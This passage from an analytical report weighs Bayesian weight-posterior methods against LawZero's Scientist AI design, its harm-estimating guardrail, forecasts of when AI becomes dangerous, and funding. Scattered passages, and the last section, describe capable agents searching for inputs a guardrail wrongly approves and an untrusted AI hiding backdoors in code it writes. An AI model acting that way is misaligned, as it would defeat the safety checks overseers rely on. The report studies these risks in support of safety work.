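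The largest computational burden comes after training, when the network makes predictions. For ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, Sommer and colleagues' settings produce 100 snapshots from each of eight chains. Those 800 copies contain about 9 billion weights in total, more than Llama-2-7B, and every prediction requires running all of them. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores. They call this the key practical bottleneck and want researchers to find ways of distilling many snapshots into a few. They answer the objection that nobody could store many copies of GPT-5 by arguing that companies able to train such a model can afford the storage. That may be true, but having the storage doesn't reduce the computation each prediction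 needs.

Sampling only part of a model reduces the problem. In the Llama experiment, the ten versions share all the layers below the last one, so those layers run only once per prediction. Sommer and Rügamer favour this approach for large models, and they cite two papers, one by Duffield and colleagues and one by Yang and colleagues, as successes in sampling low-rank adapters. But the adapter experiments in both papers used Laplace approximations, the kind of Gaussian that Sommer and Rügamer want to replace.

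### Disagreement over which method to scale

In a position paper from a year earlier, *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), Müller, Reuter and colleagues, including Rügamer, expect most Bayesian prediction to move instead to networks that never represent a weight posterior. Their method generates millions of artificial datasets from a prior and trains one network to predict a missing answer in each. Because NLL is lowest when the probabilities are right, the network learns to output the Bayesian average directly. Trained on artificial mushrooms that follow either setting A or setting B, it would learn to output 0.5 for the red spotless one in a single run. On small tables of data, one such network, TabPFN, does better in 5 seconds than rival methods do after 4 hours of tuning.

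The two papers are compatible, since TabPFN works on datasets of up to about 10,000 examples and samplers are meant for training larger networks. But together with the work on IVON and Laplace, they show that Bayesian researchers have not agreed on what to scale. Standard training also has competing optimizers, but AdamW and Muon both produce an ordinary network, so developers can switch between them and keep the same software for running it. A variational Gaussian, a set of snapshots and a prior-fitted network each need their own tools, and progress on one does little to improve the others.

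The best results come from different methods, so they don't show that any one method has caught up. IVON works at scale in pretraining, Laplace-LoRA adds little training overhead, and sampling allows the most flexible posterior. No published comparison seems to test all three on the same large language model. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* would be a natural place for one, but its nine methods include neither IVON nor a stochastic-gradient sampler.

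## Which posterior Scientist AI needs

IVON, Laplace-LoRA and the samplers estimate a posterior over weights, while Scientist AI needs one over theories or statements. Its designers, Bengio and colleagues, noted in 2025 that most earlier work combining deep learning with Bayesian modelling had tried to represent a posterior over weights. They proposed instead a single network that generates hypotheses. Better weight posteriors would therefore bring Scientist AI closer only if they helped to compute or check the posterior over theories or statements.

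### The 2025 design: theories first, answers second

The first design combines a world model, which proposes theories made of statements about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory 10 bits longer than another therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and the two become equally probable only if the data are 1,024 times more probable under the longer theory.

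The world model is a neural network that generates theories, ideally each with a frequency that matches its posterior probability. Calculating that probability exactly would require summing prior times likelihood over every possible theory, which is as infeasible as it is for weights. GFlowNets (generative flow networks), the training method that Bengio and colleagues favour, avoid the sum by using ratios. If prior times likelihood is 0.0003 for one theory and 0.0001 for another, the network should generate the first three times as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward, could produce a network that only ever generates the first.

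The inference machine is another neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories. Because it can train on examples simulated by the world model, its accuracy depends more on computing power than on the supply of real data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on as many games as the rules can generate.

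The search for theories can still miss an excellent one if the network never visits the region that contains it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the network all existing scientific theories as a starting point. Missing a theory has the same effect as covering only one peak of a weight posterior with a Gaussian, since the average leaves out an explanation that fits the data.

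The long-term plan for Scientist AI was to train all of it from scratch. In the short term, the proposal was to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses about what could go wrong with a request, and to use that model as a guardrail.

### The 2026 design: probabilities for statements

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues, many of them now at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI, published a more formal version. It has no separate world model. One network, the Predictor, directly estimates the probability that a statement is true. The system works in four stages:

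1. Sort the sources. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this stage contextualization.
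2. Train the Predictor, $Q$. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, it returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Its target is the statement posterior
$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$
where $D_n$ is the dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal models, for example one that favours short descriptions.
3. Look for explanations. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that bear on the query. The Predictor judges how likely each one is, and the system averages its answer over several such sets. Whenever a record says that someone claimed $X$, the Explainer must include "$X$ is true" among its proposals. The Predictor therefore gets practice at judging claims whose truth the data never reveal.
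4. Check the answer before releasing it. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm.

The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the recipe's chance of working at 55%, and the chance that releasing this answer causes harm at 30%. Suppose that the chance of harm would be 1% if the system stayed silent. The increase is

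$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.7$$

With a threshold of 1, say, the system withholds the answer.

Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that it therefore has no incentive to steer events, and that a dangerous Predictor would need many coordinated errors that training does nothing to encourage. Their theorem bounds the probability of ending up with one:

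$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. As an invented example, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. According to the paper, nobody can compute the real values directly.

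### What exists only as a requirement

The July 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor. Much of it lists properties that a working system must have and derives what would follow from them. For example, it describes what contextualized records should look like but gives no algorithm for producing them from ordinary text.

The training objective is a more serious gap. The paper requires a loss $J$ that is zero when $Q$ equals $P_n$ and positive for every other Predictor, which defines the optimum but not how to reach it. Nobody can compute $P_n$ at this scale, so $J$ has to move the Predictor towards the right probabilities without using them as targets. Bengio and colleagues describe the training as removing inconsistencies between the Predictor's beliefs, but they do not write down a specific loss for a large network. GFlowNet losses have the required property for a distribution over theories,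 though they were still unproven at scale in 2025.

Most records will have the form "A said $X$", while users will ask about $X$ itself. The design also relies on the Predictor learning to treat these differently in fields with few recorded facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, and they propose checking this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A separate difficulty is that a forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a prediction about prices moves them. During training, LawZero wants to ask the Predictor what would happen if it gave various answers. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

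Finally, the Predictor starts from random weights. An existing language model would keep habits it learned by imitating people, so the 2026 paper allows starting from one only for preliminary experiments. LawZero would have to train a capable model from scratch with an objective no one has yet used at scale.

### One query, two posteriors

Suppose 100 websites call a certain mushroom edible and ten call it poisonous. The first group all copied one old field guide, whose author is right about nine mushrooms in ten. The second group all cite one laboratory test that found a toxin. This test detects the toxin in 90% of poisonous mushrooms and wrongly reports it in 5% of edible ones. The query is whether the mushroom is edible.

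A language model learns what websites tend to say. A simplified model has a single weight $\theta$, the probability that a website calls this mushroom edible. Standard training sets $\theta$ to 100/110, or 0.91. If all values of $\theta$ were equally plausible beforehand, the weight posterior has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. This posterior describes how precisely the data determine $\theta$, and $\theta$ is a fact about websites.

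The statement posterior depends on how the texts came about. If the mushroom was as likely to be poisonous as edible before any evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{poisonous})}{P(\text{edible})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 2$$

The first fraction comes from the guide and the second from the test. The mushroom has a one-in-three chance of being edible, although nine in ten websites recommend it.

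Now let both claims spread until ten times as many websites repeat each one:

| | 110 websites | 1,100 websites |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate of $\theta$ | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weight posterior for $\theta$ | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.91 ± 0.01 |
| Statement posterior: the mushroom is edible | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The copies add no evidence about the mushroom, but they make the weight posterior narrower. Someone who took $\theta$ as the answer would see a Bayesian network assign more probability to the field guide's mistake. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would repeat the claims, whereas one trained on contextualized records would mostly learn about the people who make them.

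The calculation assumed the copying was known. In practice, the Explainer would have to propose it. If the Predictor, having seen the texts, gives a 95% probability to "the 100 websites copied one guide", the chance that the mushroom is poisonous becomes 0.95 × 0.67 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.63. The chance that it is poisonous if the websites did not copy is practically zero, because 100 independent authors, each right nine times in ten, would far outweigh one laboratory test.

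### An ordinary network can output a posterior

A network does not need a distribution over its weights to output a statement posterior. TabPFN, which learns from simulated datasets, already works without one. If the mushroom is edible in one third of the simulated worlds that produce the evidence above, a network trained on those worlds with an ordinary loss will learn to answer 1/3. The 2025 plan for the inference machine relies on the same effect.

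Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, analysed why the approach can work even when the real data differ from the simulated data. In their problem, each of $n$ sources produces a random count, like the yearly number of accidents at a road junction, and the task is to estimate the underlying rates. They trained a transformer on simulated batches with known rates. Minimizing squared error pushes it towards the posterior mean, just as minimizing NLL pushes a classifier towards the posterior probability. They proved that with a simple recipe for the simulated data, the error of the exact posterior mean is within roughly $1/n$ of the best achievable, whatever the real distribution of rates, provided no rate exceeds a known maximum. They assumed that the trained transformer, which has a single setting of its weights, approximates the exact posterior mean well, and checked this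 numerically.

This result is encouraging for Scientist AI, but Cannella and colleagues could write a program that generates their artificial data. No one has such a program for questions about the world in general, so the world model or the loss $J$ would have to replace it.

### Where weight uncertainty could help

The two posteriors are sometimes the same. In the first mushroom example, settings A and B amounted to two theories about what makes a mushroom poisonous, so averaging over the weights gave a statement posterior. One could hope to build Scientist AI this way, by training a Bayesian network on contextualized records and using its weight settings as theories.

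The usual prior over weights is an obstacle because it has no clear connection to how short or plausible a theory is, and the 2025 design relies heavily on a preference for short theories. Weight settings are also unreadable, whereas both versions of Scientist AI are supposed to express their theories in language that people can inspect.

A more realistic use of a weight posterior is to detect queries on which the Predictor has had too little training. The training queries would constrain the weights, so when few of them resemble a new query, many settings of the weights fit the training equally well but may answer the new query differently. Suppose a guardrail allows actions with less than a 5% chance of harm, and five draws from the posterior put the chance for one action at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 18%. The average is 4.5%, so the action would pass, but the disagreement is a reason to withhold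 approval or compute for longer. A point estimate might have returned 1% without any warning.

Disagreement between draws could also guide training. GFlowNets can concentrate on cases where the current approximation is poor, and this disagreement is one way to find them. The inference machine of the 2025 design would not need people to label these cases, because the world model can simulate more of them. The active-learning results from *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* tentatively support using disagreement to guide training.

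The suitable method depends on the stage of the plan. Laplace-LoRA and BLoB need a pretrained model, so they suit the short-term guardrail. A Predictor trained from scratch would need something like IVON. Both options require extra computation. A guarded answer takes at least three estimates (the answer itself, then the risk with and without releasing it), so ten draws for each would require at least thirty runs, not counting the Explainer's computation.

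Agreement between draws is also weak evidence of accuracy, because all the draws can share an error that comes from the training objective, the network's design or a peak that the method never found. Draws from the single Llama 3 chain, for example, agreed about Samoan when they should not have. An ensemble of separately trained Predictors might give better warnings of error, but each would have to be trained from scratch.

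### Closing the distance to the target

The strongest reason to doubt that weight posteriors matter here is how the 2026 paper defines its target. An ordinary Bayesian network averages over its weights to produce caution when data are scarce, but in the new design $P_n$ already contains that caution. If the records leave it unclear whether a mushroom is poisonous, $P_n$ is an intermediate probability, and a Predictor that has learned $P_n$ well will report it from a single setting of its weights. The remaining error is the gap between $Q$ and $P_n$, a kind of error the 2025 paper called "computational uncertainty". Bengio and colleagues treat closing this gap as an optimization problem, which takes more computing power but no additional data.

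The 2026 paper's definition of epistemic caution concerns the same gap. For a tolerance $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a query if it is nearly certain while the posterior is not. More exactly, it fails if

$$Q < \rho/2 \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q > 1-\rho/2 \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1-\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a failure would mean estimating the probability of harm at below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, as training continues, such failures become vanishingly rare among the queries users ask.

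Every failure involves a gap of more than $\rho/2$ between $Q$ and $P_n$, and by assumption gaps of any fixed size become rare, so the result follows almost immediately from assuming that the optimization succeeds. The proof requires no distribution over the Predictor's weights, and approximating one better would not make the assumption more plausible. A better optimizer might, but then IVON would have to be compared with Muon on speed and accuracy, and its spreads would be irrelevant.

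A caveat in the paper gives weight uncertainty a larger possible role. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, much as an established theory can fail under untested conditions. A guardrail may meet such queries more often than their rarity suggests, because a capable AI agent could search for them to find harmful actions that the guardrail would approve. The guarantees do not cover adversarial queries.

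For high-stakes decisions, Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin. If the Predictor's error is at most two percentage points and the limit on the probability of harm is 5%, the guardrail should approve only actions whose estimated probability of harm is below 3%. The rule is sound, but it requires a bound on the Predictor's error. They list an explicit estimator of this error in the guardrail's risk estimates as future work. A weight posterior is one candidate, but the 2025 paper suggests general methods for estimating a trained predictor's error, and these need not be Bayesian.

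Progress on weight posteriors would then be useful to Scientist AI as a source of warnings. It would not speed up the parts the design requires, which are the contextualized dataset and a loss minimized by the statement posterior.

### Language models trained towards Bayesian answers

Some research on language models bears more directly on those parts. One line of it concerns reasoning. When a model works through a question before answering, its chain of thought is a hidden explanation $z$ that connects the question $x$ to the answer $y$. The posterior over explanations is

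$$p(z \mid x, y) \propto p(z, y \mid x)$$

A language model can compute the joint probability of any given reasoning chain and answer, but it cannot sample directly from the posterior over chains given the answer, because it writes the chain before it reaches the answer. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed to work by Hu, Jain and others, who fine-tuned a language model with a GFlowNet objective to produce chains approximately in proportion to their joint probabilities. If three chains have joint probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the model should write the first chain half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

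This method, called amortized inference, does most of the computation once, during training, so that each new question needs little. The Explainer would work similarly. But the probabilities in the formula come from a language model, so they measure how likely a chain of words is. In the mushroom example, "the field guide recommends it, so it is edible" could score well. Scientist AI's Explainer would have to propose statements for the Predictor to judge true or false.

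The other line of research trains a model on the outputs of an exact Bayesian calculation. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights for a user and then learns which one the user preferred. The model isn't told the user's tastes in departure time, duration, stops and price, which stay the same in every round. Each taste has five possible values, so there are at most $5^4 = 625$ combinations, few enough for a short program to update the probability of every one by Bayes' rule.

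Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights. One learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the other from the flights users actually preferred. The model trained on the recommendations agreed with the program on 84% of test cases, and the other agreed on 69%. Guessing would give 33%. This score favours a model trained to copy the program, so the evidence from inside the networks is more interesting.

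The researchers could decode approximate posteriors for the user's tastes from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. They then overwrote part of each model's internal activity with a pattern that represented a different taste. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations matched what the new belief implied 77% of the time, against 52% for the other model, where chance was 50%. They also fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement with the program by two points, to 86%, and the other model's by nine, to 78%. The Bayesian-trained model was therefore already using most of the information in its beliefs, and its remaining errors came largely from inaccuracies in those beliefs.

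Both models are point estimates, with no posterior over their weights. Fine-tuning on Bayesian answers still gave one of them usable beliefs about a hidden fact, which is roughly what the Predictor is meant to have. The success is narrow, though. The models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did, perhaps because they learned from its recommendations and never saw its probabilities. The training signal also came from an exact calculation over 625 possibilities, and there is no such program to copy for open-ended statements about the world.

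However, the flight task would be a good test of whether weight uncertainty can estimate error, because the right posterior is available for every query. Researchers could fine-tune the same model with IVON or a Bayesian adapter and measure whether its draws disagree most where its answers are furthest from the exact ones. An ensemble of ordinary fine-tuned models would be the baseline. Tsvilodub and colleagues included neither a Bayesian fine-tuned model nor an ensemble.

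## The cases compared, and set against the calendar

The table lists the main cases in which researchers put a probability distribution over the weights of a large network. The developers measured the gains themselves, against ordinary training or fine-tuning, not against temperature scaling.

| Method and year | Model | Weights with a distribution | Gain | Main extra cost | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
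| Laplace-LoRA, 2023 | Llama-2-7B | 6 million | NLL from 3.15 to 0.60 on Winogrande-small | About 1% in training, much more memory at prediction | Developers, then the SRI benchmark |
| IVON, 2024 | GPT-2, 773 million weights | 773 million | Perplexity from 13.0 to 12.6 | About 20% in training, measured on two smaller networks | Developers, with a repeat at 125 million weights by an overlapping team |
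| SGHMC, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 218 million | AUROC for unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but a higher loss on English | Ten chains to train and run | Developers |
| BLoB, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 2 million | Average NLL from 1.53 to 0.53 | 10–18% in training, ten runs per prediction | Developers, then the SRI benchmark |
| IVON-LoRA, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 4 million | Accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9% | Under 1% in training, ten runs per prediction if averaging | Developers |
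| ScalaBL, 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,032 | Average NLL from 0.38 to 0.27 | Ten runs per prediction | Developers, who also ran the SRI benchmark |
| Score-based method, 2026 | Vision transformer, 305 million weights | 305 million | Error from 8.1% to 7.7% on pet photographs | About 110% in training | Developer |

The largest models used with Bayesian methods grew from 7 billion weights in 2023 to 32 billion in 2025, but no method in the table has put a distribution over more weights than the 773 million that IVON reached in 2024. Bayesian methods reached larger models mainly by giving fewer weights a distribution. Laplace-LoRA treated fewer than one weight in a thousand as uncertain, and ScalaBL about one in 31 million.

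Shrinking the Bayesian part of the model did little harm on the question sets researchers used, but it also means the 32-billion-weight result is almost no evidence about whether Bayesian training works at that scale. The methods' own developers also produced nearly all of the results.

### A distribution over every weight, but not from scratch

The newest case, from February 2026, goes against the trend by giving all 305 million weights a distribution. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* fits that distribution by comparing its score with the posterior's. A distribution's score is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. Researchers can compute the posterior's score without knowing the evidence $p(D)$, because $p(D)$ is constant with respect to the weights and its gradient is therefore zero.

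For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score at a distance $d$ above the mean is $-d/\sigma^2$. If the posterior for one weight has a $\sigma$ of 0.1, its score 0.05 above the mean is −5. A fitted Gaussian with the same mean but a $\sigma$ of 0.2 has a score of −1.25 there, so the fit is too wide and the method narrows it. A second term keeps each new fit close to the previous one, which lets the method work with noisy gradients from small batches.

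The new method was meant to address the fact that ordinary variational learning tends to settle on one peak of the posterior. On artificial targets with several peaks, it came closer to the true distribution when it fitted a mixture of Gaussians. But on the vision transformer it fitted a single mean-field Gaussian, which has only one peak, so it lost that advantage.

It also started from trained weights and used them as the mean of the prior, so the prior already contains most of what the network knows. As with adapters, the posterior covers only what fine-tuning on a small dataset left uncertain. On the pet photographs, accuracy improved by about as much as it varied between runs. Calibration was better than with an older variational method (an ECE of 0.036 against 0.060), but the paper gives no ECE for the ordinary network and no result for temperature scaling. Each training step took 0.43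 seconds, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training, though memory use rose by only 10%.

### The gap in compute

IVON's largest GPT-2 run therefore remains the best measure of how far Bayesian pretraining has come. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times (7.73\times10^{8}) \times (4.92\times10^{10}) \approx 2.3\times10^{20}$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, or 2.2 million times as many. It also estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute takes about nine years to grow 2.2 million-fold. The gap is probably wider now, because Grok 4 dates from mid-2025 and companies seldom publish the size of their newest runs.

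The ratio reflects budgets more than IVON's limits. The GPT-2 run needed eight graphics processors for at most three days, and nobody has reported a larger attempt that failed. Training a network with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens (the Chinchilla amount) would take about $1.2\times10^{22}$ operations, or 53 times IVON's largest run. At the same speed per processor, this would take roughly two weeks on 100 A100s. Many companies and some universities could pay for it, and the result would be much more informative than any extrapolation.

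Extrapolation fails because the result depends on which cases one compares. From Laplace-LoRA in 2023 to ScalaBL in 2025, total model size grew 4.6-fold. If that rate continued, Bayesian methods would reach 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek's largest model, around 2030. Over the same two years, however, the number of weights with a distribution fell from 6 million to 1,032, and extrapolating that decline gives no date at all. From IVON in 2024 to the score-based method in 2026, that number fell by more than half. Language models pretrained with a variational method effectively provide only one point in time, which is too few to show a trend, because the three GPT-2 sizes come from the same paper and the later repeat used the smallest of them.

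As of early December 2026, no developer of a frontier model appears to have described training one with a distribution over its weights. DeepSeek and NVIDIA report using Muon, AdamW and similar optimizers. Most leading companies publish little about training, so the absence of such reports is only moderate evidence that they don't use Bayesian methods. But if a Bayesian method clearly lowered the cost of pretraining, developers of open models would probably be using it too.

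### How soon dangerous capabilities may arrive

A gap of this size matters more if there is little time to close it, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much less than decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they try to date a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In November 2026, all of them thought this would likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

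Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Of the several methods they then applied, simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

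The forecast depends heavily on one rough estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the probability of a speedup this large by November below 4%, and they had not worked out why the model was wrong. Events may be moving faster than anyone expected, or METR's figure may be too high.

The same group's earlier work supports a slower forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped to write. In February, measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, preliminary data had raised the figure to about 75%.

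Wiblin gives reasons in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* why it could take longer still. Models are best at well-specified software tasks that a computer can check. As AI takes over the coding, researchers are left with messier work, and automating that could lag by many years. Success rates on long tasks are also uneven. METR's rule of thumb is that if a model completes half of a set of tasks on average, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Wiblin recorded this in July, before METR's estimate, but the argument still applies, because making research 1.7 times faster is far from replacing every researcher.

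Taken together, the dated forecasts run from early 2027 to mid-2029, with a real possibility of later dates.

### LawZero's schedule and resources

LawZero's first results would fall inside that period. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast about AI, interviewed Bengio on 16 April 2026. LawZero had then raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thought this would be enough for a proof of concept, which would have two parts:

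- Train networks with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, using the Scientist AI objective and contextualized data, and compare them with ordinary networks of the same size trained on the same data.
- Take a larger pretrained model and fine-tune it towards the same objective, measuring whether deceptive behaviour declines as fine-tuning continues.

The fine-tuned model would be more capable but would lose the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. A full-scale model with the guarantees would cost billions. Bengio also said that most of the open models LawZero tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it harder to show that the new objective leaves a model's abilities intact.

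LawZero's resources have grown since. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, without saying how much. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Even the full sum is far below the billions that a frontier-sized training run would cost, but it could easily pay for many runs at 10 billion weights.

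According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with a guardrail for other companies' models as the first use. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* quotes LawZero employee Saine, who hopes for a completely new model only "maybe at the end".

Wiblin, who conducted the April interview, puts the critics' worry to Bengio: the leading models improve quickly and catching up with them is expensive, so LawZero may not finish in time to make a difference. Bengio answers that his plan gives some protection whenever time runs out. A rough guardrail comes first and reduces the risk somewhat, which leaves more time to build the versions with stronger guarantees. This is a good answer for the guardrail, but it doesn't help with the guarantees, because a rough version built by fine-tuning has none.

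### Scientist AI as a full alternative

Bayesian training could contribute most if LawZero, a company or a group of governments built Scientist AI from scratch to compete with frontier models. Bengio thinks the agentic version, which could replace today's AI agents, needs about as much compute as the best existing models and "might take more years than months". If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, this version will almost certainly come too late. On the slower forecast, a full-scale training run would have to start in 2028 at the latest, with an objective nobody has yet tested on a large network.

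Faster Bayesian training would shorten only the training run. In an invented schedule, a project spends 12 months developing the data and the objective, 12 raising money and securing chips, and 6 training. An optimizer 1.3 times as fast would save about 1.4 of those 30 months. IVON, which took about 20% longer than AdamW on GPT-2, would add 1.2 months. A project that wanted speed could use Muon and do without a distribution over the weights, since the Predictor's target is a posterior over statements.

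Delays in the other steps would take more compute to make up for. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a project that starts training a year late needs five times the compute to match its rivals.

Bayesian optimizers might fit the plan better than this suggests in one respect. IVON and SGHMC both add noise to training, and Bengio mentioned noise injected into gradient descent as one of the properties of training that lead to the guarantees. But simpler kinds of noise might work just as well, and nobody appears to have checked whether IVON's noise meets the conditions of the proof. For now, a reasonable estimate is that faster Bayesian training would bring a full Scientist AI forward by a month or two at best, and more likely not at all.

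### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The guardrail is the version most likely to be built before the forecast dates. Bengio expects it to need less compute than a full alternative because it specialises in predicting harm, and LawZero could make one by fine-tuning an open model. In the SRI benchmark, training a Bayesian adapter took 5 to 20 minutes. A guardrail would need more data and longer runs, but doubling the speed of Bayesian training would save very little time on a project that takes a year or more.

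Better uncertainty estimates would be more useful than faster ones if they identified queries on which the guardrail is wrong. LawZero may not need a weight posterior to get them. Bengio said in April that the Predictor would also output a confidence interval around each probability, and that he had a recipe for training it to do this. The theoretical guarantees don't depend on these intervals. If the recipe works, the guardrail will get its warnings from a single run, and a weight posterior would have to give better warnings to justify ten runs.

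To reduce computation, the guardrail could make one estimate for every action and draw nine more only when the first is close to the limit. If that happens for 5% of actions, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45 runs per action instead of 10. But this misses the most dangerous errors. An action with a first estimate of 0.5% would pass at once, even if other draws would have given an 18% chance of harm.

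The problem is worse when a capable agent is looking for such errors. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that training can keep the agent away from areas where the guardrail is unsure. A company that adds LawZero's guardrail to its own agent would not have this protection. Bayesian adapters could help here if their draws disagreed on adversarial queries, but none of the experiments in the table tested whether they do.

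In this scenario, faster Bayesian training would save days or weeks. A more reliable posterior might make the guardrail noticeably better. LawZero could test this in 2027 by adding a Bayesian adapter to its prototype and comparing the resulting warnings with those from its own confidence intervals and from a small ensemble.

### Scientist AI under a slowdown

The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues call for one. The idea has support within the industry. Wiblin points to *Pacing the frontier*, a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies ask for an international effort to build tools for managing the speed of AI development.

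The effect on Scientist AI would depend on how long a slowdown lasted. Six months might let LawZero finish a guardrail and its first small networks, but would probably not be enough to prepare a full-scale run. Two or three years could be enough. If frontier compute stayed level for two years instead of growing fivefold each year, Scientist AI would also need only one twenty-fifth of the compute it would otherwise need to match the frontier.

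Research on weight posteriors could contribute most in this scenario. There would be time to train a network of 10 billion weights with IVON, compare it with a well-tuned Muon run and test whether models sampled from its posterior disagree where its answers are wrong. If they did, LawZero could build this error estimate into a full-sized Predictor from the beginning, and Bengio's safety margin requires some estimate of that kind. Speed would still not be the reason to do this, because a slowdown makes time less scarce. A long slowdown would also give LawZero time to train several Predictors and use them as an ensemble, which current evidence suggests is at least as good a source of warnings.

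### When AI does the research

AI that accelerates its own development could also accelerate work on Scientist AI. If it speeds up both equally, the order of events stays the same. For example, if Scientist AI needs another 36 months of work at the old pace and dangerous capabilities need 14, a 1.7-fold speedup reduces these to about 21 and 8 months. Scientist AI then arrives 13 months after dangerous capabilities instead of 22.

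AI will probably speed up the leading companies' work more than LawZero's. The companies use their strongest models before anyone else can, and have far more compute to run them on. LawZero's schedule also includes steps that AI does little to shorten, such as negotiating with governments and building data centres.

Wiblin notes that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results automatically. Optimizer research qualifies because each experiment ends with a loss and a training time. Teams of AI agents could try thousands of variants of IVON, tune each one properly and perhaps find a variational Muon, which nobody has yet tested on a language model. Bayesian training could then catch up within months, and the few points in the table would be a poor guide to its future.

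Scientist AI's main open problem has no such score, because nobody can compute the correct probability of most statements about people or politics. An automated search therefore can't easily measure whether a new objective has moved a large Predictor closer to those probabilities. Agents could test objectives on problems with known posteriors, like the flight recommendations, and on mathematical statements and program outputs, but they would have to assume that success there carries over. So automated research may improve weight posteriors quickly while doing much less for the statement posterior that Scientist AI needs.

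Using AI agents for this work would also introduce the risk that Scientist AI is supposed to remove. In the April interview, Bengio's most urgent request was that companies not let an untrusted AI design the next generation, because it could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to check. An untrusted AI could do the same in code it writes for LawZero. Checking that code thoroughly would use up some of the time the agents saved.
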